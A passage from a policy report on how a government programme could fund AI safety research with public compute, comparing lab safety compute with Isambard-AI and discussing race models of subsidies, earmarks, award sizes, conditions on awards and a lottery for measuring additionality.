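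The reports might also be too imprecise for this purpose. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a lab's total compute, the error could exceed the amount the lab uses for safety.

### One lab's safety teams against a national machine

As a rough comparison, suppose a lab has 1 million H100-equivalents, uses 60% of them for research and gives 6% of the research compute to safety. Its safety teams would then have 36,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times the 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine.

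| | Round numbers | Anthropic, end of 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 (rough projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute, in H100-equivalents | 1 million | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
| Research (60%) | 600,000 | 720,000 | 1.44 million |
| Safety (6% of research) | 36,000 | 43,000 | 86,000 |
| Compared with Isambard-AI | 6.6 times | 7.9 times | 16 times |

These figures depend on several assumptions:

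- **Total compute.** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic at 1.1–1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, depending on how many of its chips were Amazon's less efficient Trainium2. The estimate starts from an OpenAI memo about Anthropic's electrical capacity, and OpenAI is a competitor. The July column assumes that compute doubled in six months, as Anthropic's spending on it did. Higher chip prices may account for some of that increase.
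- **Research share.** Epoch AI takes the 60% from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running them for customers. This treats a dollar of spending as the same amount of computing in both uses. The registration statement implies that at least 62% of compute spending in 2025, and 73% in early 2026, went to something other than paying customers. But that includes free users and the company's own use of its models.
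- **Safety share.** All three columns apply the 6% from one week in July 2026, including to the end of 2025.
- **Chips.** Each Isambard-AI chip counts as one H100. Epoch AI converts other chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, a less precise format than the one behind this report's estimates of training operations.

The comparison also overstates the public side's safety compute, because Isambard-AI serves medicine, materials science and many other subjects. If a tenth of its time went to safety, the lab in the first column would have about 66 times as much safety compute as Isambard-AI.

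A small change inside a lab can therefore match a large public investment. If the lab in the first column raised safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 7%, its safety teams would gain 6,000 H100-equivalents, more than all of Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million. A government could try to get this increase through regulation instead of buying chips, but the lab would still choose which experiments to run.

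Gan models where the extra compute should come from. Taking it from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capability research delays better models, which also gives safety researchers more time before those models arrive. In his main example, taking it from capability research does less harm once that research uses more than 64% of a lab's compute, because each percentage point removed then causes less delay. Using Anthropic's 2026 accounts, he concludes that the compute should come from capability research. That conclusion could change if free users account for much of the 73%.

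### What the public machine could train

Isambard-AI looks much larger beside a single training run. At 40% utilisation, it can perform this many operations in a year:

5,448 chips × 31.5 million seconds × 9.9×10^14 operations per second × 40% ≈ 7×10^25 operations

That is a little over two-thirds of the 10^26 operations above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. At 30–50% utilisation, the yearly total is about 5×10^25 to 8.5×10^25 operations.

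This assumes that one team has the whole machine, that it never breaks down and that the first attempt works. It also leaves out the experiments a lab runs before the final training run. Britain could not expect to get a model as good as Anthropic's from the same number of operations, because labs keep many of their training methods secret.

A public machine could train one very large model a year, but that would leave no time for its other users. The same year of computing could support about 240 experiments the size of the pathogen-filtering study, even at the higher estimate of 200,000 GPU-hours each.

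### Why equal compute need not buy equal safety

Doubling the compute for safety research probably does not double what researchers learn. Gan assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute:

learning = ½ + ½ × √(new share ÷ old share)

If the share doubles, learning rises by only about 21%. Under the same formula, adding all of Isambard-AI to a lab that already had 36,000 H100-equivalents for safety would raise learning by less than 4%. The formula is an assumption and describes a single lab. But if it is roughly right, a public machine would add little by doing more of the safety work a large lab already does.

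A GPU-hour also has advantages inside a lab that it lacks outside. Anthropic (2026) maintains that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, and says its research institute has information that only the builders of such systems possess. The company benefits if people believe this, but it is plainly true for some work. A lab's researchers can look for deception in a model months before its release, compare it with earlier versions and examine its training data. If they find a training method that reduces deception, the lab can use it in the next model, whereas a university team would first have to persuade a lab to try it.

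However, a lab's safety teams mostly work on the models their employer sells. They have less reason to check a competitor's safety claims, or to ask whether a safer but slower and less profitable design would be worth building. A company that keeps its weights private also gains little from finding safeguards that still work after strangers retrain a model. Researchers outside the labs can work on all three problems, and *Deep Ignorance* addresses the last.

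The benefit of safety compute also depends on whether the results are published. A lab that discovers a flaw common to all large models and tells nobody can protect only its own users, while a public programme that requires publication can warn every developer, even with far fewer GPU-hours.

A public funder could more easily avoid duplicating private labs' work if it knew what the labs were studying. The project descriptions that Dean and Larsen propose would help, even if the percentages beside them were too rough to audit.

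## How to write a programme that buys safety research

A public funder can't match a frontier lab's safety compute, but it can pay for work the labs have little reason to do. Suppose a ministry has 10 million H100 GPU-hours to give away in a year, about the output of 1,140 chips running constantly. It should settle the decisions below before the first call opens, because some can't be made later. For example, it can't draw lots after it has chosen the winners by score.

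### Whom to fund: what happens when developers get cheap compute

Most public programmes give some of their compute to companies that build AI models, which can use it to make their models safer or stronger. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use a model of a race between developers to work out which effect is larger.

Each developer in the model buys compute at a given price and divides it between safety and performance. All of them choose at the same time. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's performance, so one with twice its only rival's performance wins two times in three. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer bears a cost. Two formulas link compute to results:

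performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

The odds of safety are the chance that a developer avoids causing a disaster, divided by the chance that it causes one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra compute. The most important term is θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance rises. Performance has no effect on the odds of safety if θ is 0, but if θ is 1, doubling performance halves those odds unless the developer does more safety work.

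Suppose two identical developers each have odds of 4 to 1 of avoiding a disaster, which is an 80% chance. If their risks are independent, there is a 64% chance that neither causes one. If α and β are both ½, four times the compute doubles the result. Now suppose compute becomes so cheap that both developers use four times as much for each purpose. Performance doubles, and the extra safety compute would have doubled the odds of safety if performance had stayed the same.

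| θ | Effect of doubled performance on the odds | Each developer's new odds | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 8 to 1 | 79% |
| 1 | Halves them | 4 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | Quarters them | 2 to 1 | 44% |

Cheaper compute therefore makes this race safer if θ is below 1 and more dangerous if θ is above 1. The example assumes the developers keep splitting their compute in the same proportions. In the full model they can change the split, but Jensen and colleagues still find that the effect reverses at θ = α/β, which is 1 here.

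Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite one encouraging result from 2022, when Bai and colleagues found that helpful and harmless language models improve in similar ways as they get larger. But those chatbots were much weaker than today's models.

### Which developer to subsidise

A subsidy for one developer can do harm even if that developer is careful, because its rivals may neglect safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy removes this problem, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, and it is then free to concentrate on safety. Few governments could pay for a subsidy that large, and even fewer would want to create a monopoly.

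With a moderate subsidy that halves one developer's price, the best choice depends on who can cause a disaster:

| Difference between two developers | If either can cause a disaster | If only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| One is better at turning compute into performance | Subsidise the weaker one if θ is low and the stronger one if θ is high | Subsidise the stronger one, unless θ is below −1 |
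| One thinks safety is much harder to achieve | No reliable rule | Subsidise the one who thinks it is harder |
| One would lose more in a disaster | Often subsidise the one who would lose less | Often subsidise the one who would lose less |

If θ is very high, giving nobody a subsidy can be safer than any of these choices.

The last row is the most surprising. A developer with a lot to lose won't cut safety much when its rival gets cheap chips, though the rival would cut safety if the positions were reversed. So helping the less careful developer can relieve the pressure on it without making the careful one reckless. "Fund the responsible company" is therefore not a reliable rule in this model, unless its competitors think safety is almost effortless and only the winner can cause a disaster.

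These results depend on several assumptions. The prize is fixed, so developers gain nothing from stronger AI except a better chance of winning. If they also value getting the prize sooner, even an enormous subsidy might not make the leader careful. Developers can't enter or leave the race, and compute is their only input. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them mathematically.

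The model also assumes a change in the price of every hour a developer buys, whereas a public allocation is a fixed gift of hours. Suppose a company would have rented 5 million GPU-hours anyway and the ministry gives it 1 million. The next hour still costs the market price, so in the model the company makes the same choices as before and keeps the savings. A company short of cash would behave differently, and so would one whose voucher covers 30% of everything it rents. Giving free hours to a rich developer may therefore not improve safety at all, and giving them to a struggling one may bring another competitor into the race.

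Having more competitors could itself be a problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. A government may still want more domestic AI companies for economic reasons, but it shouldn't count their general computing time as safety spending.

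### Subsidies in an ordinary market

Many safety problems are less dramatic than a race to build dangerous AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Both the supplier and the firms can pay for extra safety training, and the firms bear the cost of accidents.

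In this market, a subsidy to the supplier can fail to improve safety. If each agency wants 100 units of safety training in its chatbot and the supplier provides 60, the agency adds 40. If the government pays the supplier to provide 80, the agency adds only 20 and the total stays at 100. Tsoy concludes that the government should subsidise the agencies as long as they do some safety training themselves. Under one version of the formula, halving their costs would raise the total by 41%. If the supplier already does so much that the agencies add nothing, the subsidy should go to the supplier.

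Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so we can learn little from these results about loss of control or biological weapons. But the example of the travel agencies shows how a subsidy can fail the additionality test even if the recipient spends all of it on safety.

### The case for funding teams outside the race

The ministry can avoid most of these difficulties by giving its compute to universities, non-profit groups and public testing institutes. Jensen and colleagues note that their warning about subsidies doesn't apply to someone who cares only about safety. A university that publishes a better safeguard makes safety cheaper for every developer, which corresponds to a higher A in the model. Developers may then spend a little less on safety themselves, which could cancel some of the benefit.

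Outsiders can't change how companies train their models, so the ministry could reserve a few awards for teams with a written agreement with a company to test their method on its models. It could also fund a public institute that would use the results itself, as the nuclear weapons laboratories did.

Developers could still receive compute in exchange for meeting a specific condition, such as passing a safety audit. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary for general readers, Jensen judges that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for companies that pass an audit is probably much better.

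### Whether to earmark a share for safety

An earmark of 20% would reserve 2 million GPU-hours, or about 228 chips running all year. Safety teams would not have to compete with fusion or drug discovery projects before reviewers who know those fields better. Researchers would also know that computing time will be available next year, which matters when they are deciding whether to train students in the subject.

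The amount an earmark adds depends on what safety would have received without it. In a programme of 10 million GPU-hours, a 20% earmark reserves 2 million for safety. If safety projects would have won 12% of the hours in open competition, the earmark adds only 800,000. If they would have won 25%, it adds nothing. It could even reduce the total, because reviewers in the open competition may reject safety proposals on the grounds that safety has its own fund.

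Opponents' stronger objection, after the arithmetic, is that there may not be enough good safety proposals to fill the earmark. The ministry would then reject an excellent medical project to fund a mediocre safety project, or leave chips idle. Researchers would quickly notice that the safety competition was easier to win and rewrite their applications to fit it. The ministry would struggle to stop them, because people disagree about what counts as safety research. Opponents therefore think it should improve its reviewing and choose the best science in any field.

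The objection is a good reason not to earmark too much, but careful rules can deal with most of it. The ministry can set a minimum standard for safety proposals, return any hours that good proposals don't fill to the open competition halfway through the year, and let safety teams apply to both competitions. Open competition doesn't select on scientific merit alone either, because the AI programmes in Britain and the United States already choose priority subjects. Favouring fusion energy in a call is as much a political choice as favouring oversight of AI.

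Little direct evidence exists on how such earmarks perform, but Gan offers some from a model of a single lab. In the model, a regulator fixes the lab's compute shares before learning how safety research works. Gan compares the resulting chance of catastrophe with what it would have been if a fully informed regulator had chosen from the same options. In the ten versions without capability spillover, the fixed shares raised that chance by at most 0.28 percentage points. With spillover, the largest gap in the main case was 5.9 points, because safety work that also advances capability delays the lab less, and an informed regulator would therefore have required more of it.

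Knowing in advance whether there was spillover closed that gap completely, while knowing whether safety research was weak didn't reduce it at all. If the same is true of public programmes, the ministry should put more effort into checking how projects affect capabilities than into predicting which safety methods will succeed. But the numbers come from a hypothetical scenario about a company, so they are only suggestive.

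Nothing, including Gan's model, shows that 20% is the right share. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A new programme could ask applicants for short outlines of safety projects before setting the share. If the promising projects need a total of 1.2 million GPU-hours, a 20% earmark would be too large for the first year.

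### How large the awards should be

The same 2 million GPU-hours can support very different research, depending on how the ministry divides them.

| Division | What each award could support |
|---|---|
| 400 awards of 5,000 | Tests of an idea on small or finished models |
| 40 awards of 50,000 | Eight models of 6.9 billion parameters at the lower estimate of training time, or two at the higher |
| 10 awards of 200,000 | The whole ten-model pathogen-filtering experiment at the higher estimate |
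| 1 award of 2 million | A single training run of about 2.8×10^24 operations |

Forty equal awards would each be too small to cover the pathogen-filtering experiment, even at the lower estimate, though they would look fair and reach more universities. Large awards are riskier, because one failed project would use up a tenth of the earmark. They also favour established groups, whose previous results make them look safer.

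Awards in stages reduce the risk. The ministry could divide the earmark like this:

- 40 awards of 5,000 GPU-hours, for teams with an untested idea
- 14 awards of 50,000, for teams that have made a small version work
- 5 awards of 200,000, for experiments that can't be any smaller
- 100,000 GPU-hours in reserve, for repeating important results and for urgent tests of new models

A team should be able to move up a stage within a few weeks, without waiting for next year's call. It should also be able to skip a stage if it has done the early work elsewhere.

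The ministry must also choose how quickly to spend a multi-year compute budget. In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early is more valuable because it reduces the danger at every later stage. But chips improve over time, which is a reason to wait. A reasonable compromise is to rent chips for the first years instead of buying a machine that won't be ready until the third year.

### What to pay for besides chips

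H100s rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price the whole programme is worth $29.5 million, the earmark $5.9 million and an award of 50,000 GPU-hours about $148,000. A ministry that owns its chips doesn't pay rent, but it gives up the same amount by not renting them to someone else.

Prices vary too much for the ministry to fix the earmark in dollars. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the higher price, $5.9 million would buy 33 awards of 50,000 GPU-hours instead of 40. Prices may also soon fall, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a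 sudden surplus of servers. The call should also name the chip, because Nvidia's newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, and 2 million hours at that price would cost $19 million.

Many teams need staff as well as computing time. Britain's Innovator route offered computing time but no cash, as Startup Mag notes, though it did let research software engineers lead projects. The budget below adds staff to the earmark, using round salary figures chosen for illustration.

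| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 2 million GPU-hours at $2.95 | $5.9 million |
| Four engineers at $200,000 each | $0.8 million |
| One researcher for a year on each of 20 teams without other funding, at $100,000 | $2.0 million |
| Repeating key results and following up applicants | $0.3 million |
| **Total** | **$9.0 million** |

The engineers are the easiest expense to justify. They would pay for themselves if they got 14% more useful work out of each GPU-hour. Khandelwal and colleagues tuned training runs and made them more than four times faster on average. Even a ministry with only $5.9 million should probably hire the engineers and spend the rest on 1.73 million GPU-hours.

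Salaries are harder to justify, because another agency may already be paying them. But without them the programme can reach only teams that already have a grant for their subject. Paying 20 researchers costs as much as 680,000 GPU-hours, which is a good use of the money if those hours would otherwise go to teams that have nobody free to use them.

### Which conditions to attach

Existing programmes set many conditions about paperwork but few about safety. A safety programme needs only a handful of conditions, and each should either make the results more useful or help the ministry judge them.

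| Condition | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the result even if the method failed | Other teams don't repeat the failure | Some companies will stay away |
| Get a safety review before releasing weights that could help someone cause serious harm | The ministry can stop a dangerous release | Delay, and the need for expert reviewers |
| Report other compute the team had or was offered | Evidence of additionality | Teams may leave offers out |
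| Give back hours the team no longer needs | Less idle time | Teams may waste hours to avoid losing them |
| Pass an independent safety audit (developers only) | The subsidy rewards safe conduct | Audits are expensive, and a developer may prefer to pay for its own chips |

Tsoy's model helps explain how demanding the audit should be. A minimum safety level below what firms would choose anyway changes nothing, while a very strict one can lead them to stop using the AI model altogether. The ministry has even less room to be strict than a regulator, because a company can avoid the conditions by refusing the free compute. An audit is therefore most likely to work on small developers that badly need the chips and least likely to work on frontier labs.

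The conditions should also protect the team. A company that donates some of the compute should not be able to delay or veto a paper about its own products. The ministry should promise not to cancel projects over changes in its political priorities. And a team that finds something unexpected should be free to follow it, as long as the new work still addresses a safety question. Otherwise researchers have an incentive to propose predictable projects.

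The ministry gains more influence from deciding whether to renew an award than from any rule about the first one. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend making the funding and renewal of AI systems designed as public goods depend on regular reports on their outcomes. The same approach could work for research teams, as long as the ministry counts a sound experiment with a disappointing result as a success.

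### How a lottery would measure additionality

Winners of a competition usually do better than losers, but this doesn't show how much the award helped, because reviewers chose applicants who already looked better. A lottery among middle-ranked applicants removes that difference. UKRI already settles some of its awards partly by chance. The ministry would mainly have to follow up the losers as carefully as the winners.

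A programme might make 40 awards a year, each of 50,000 GPU-hours. A staged programme could run the same test among awards of the same size, but it would take longer to collect enough projects.

1. Before the call, the ministry defines a safety output. This could be a public result on a safety question, within 18 months, that independent assessors consider sound.
2. Reviewers sort the applications. The best 15 get awards without a draw, and the weakest get nothing.
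3. The 50 applications in the middle enter a draw for the remaining 25 awards.
4. The ministry repeats the draw with new applicants the next year, which gives it 50 winners and 50 losers in all.
5. Eighteen months after each draw, assessors who don't know who won examine everything that both groups have published.

Suppose 30% of the losers and 55% of the winners produce a safety output. Since the winners were chosen at random, about 30% of them would probably have produced one anyway. The programme is responsible for the other 25 percentage points, or a little under half of the winners' successes.

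The 50 winners used 2.5 million GPU-hours, worth about $7.4 million. Only 12 or 13 of their 27 or 28 successes were additional, so each additional result cost about $590,000. Dividing by all the successes would give a cost of about $270,000 each, but the higher figure is the one to compare with other ways of paying for safety research. It may still be a good price.

Assessors should count all of a team's work, including work on its own machines, because an award can free those machines for capability research.

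By the usual statistical standard, a test of this size would detect a rise from 30% to 55% about three times in four, but a rise from 30% to 40% less than one time in five. To detect the smaller rise reliably, the ministry would need about 360 projects in each group, so several countries would have to run the same lottery and combine their results.

The lottery measures the effect only on middle-ranked teams. The effect on the best teams may be smaller, because they may be more likely to find compute elsewhere. Some losing teams will win an award the following year. The ministry should still count them as losers in the comparison, although this will make the programme look slightly less effective than it was. Losing teams have little reason to answer questions, so the ministry should pay them for their time.

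A count of results doesn't measure how much safer AI has become. Gan's model measures safety knowledge by how much it reduces the chance of catastrophe, but nobody can yet measure that reduction for a real paper. The assessors could at least record whether a developer, regulator or other research group has used each result.

A draw gives public money to weaker projects only if reviewers can tell that the 20th-ranked application is better than the 40th. The ministry can check this by testing whether higher-ranked winners did better than lower-ranked ones.

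### Signs that the programme is failing

The lottery takes three years or more to give an answer, and some failures are visible much sooner.

| Failure | Early sign | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled projects | Outside assessors count fewer projects as safety research than the applicants did | Judge the planned experiment, not the stated aim |
| Idle time | Many teams have used less than a third of their hours by the midpoint | Send engineers, then reassign the hours |
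| Awards too small to use | Requests bunch at the upper limit, and teams drop repeat runs or shrink their models | Make fewer, larger awards |
| Capability spillover | Companies adopt the results mainly to make models stronger or cheaper | Count spillover when choosing the next projects |
| Replacement of other funding | Rejected teams carry out the same projects elsewhere | Favour teams and costs that nobody else will fund |

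Relabelling is easiest to measure after a project ends. If applicants described all 40 projects as safety research and assessors agree about 28, only 1.4 million of the 2 million earmarked GPU-hours went to safety research. Some of the gap will reflect honest disagreement rather than relabelling.

A programme should find out why a team has left compute time unused before blaming it. The team's code may not run on the machine, or the team may have found a way to do the experiment with less compute. In the second case, it should be able to return the spare hours without hurting its chances next time.

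Capability spillover is the hardest failure to judge. One practical test is whether a company would have paid for the work anyway. If so, the project probably adds little safety research and may help developers build stronger models sooner, so the ministry loses little by turning it down. Companies have less reason to fund a method that slows a model down or exposes a flaw in a popular product, so such work is a better use of public money.

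The ministry should decide in advance what it will do if the lottery winners produce no more safety research than the losers. With 50 projects in each group, the true rise could be as much as about 18 percentage points even if the results were identical, so cancelling the programme would be premature. The ministry could keep running the lottery and offer half of the new winners a researcher's salary or access to a lab's models along with their GPU-hours. If those teams did much better than the other new winners, a shortage of chips had probably not been holding them back.
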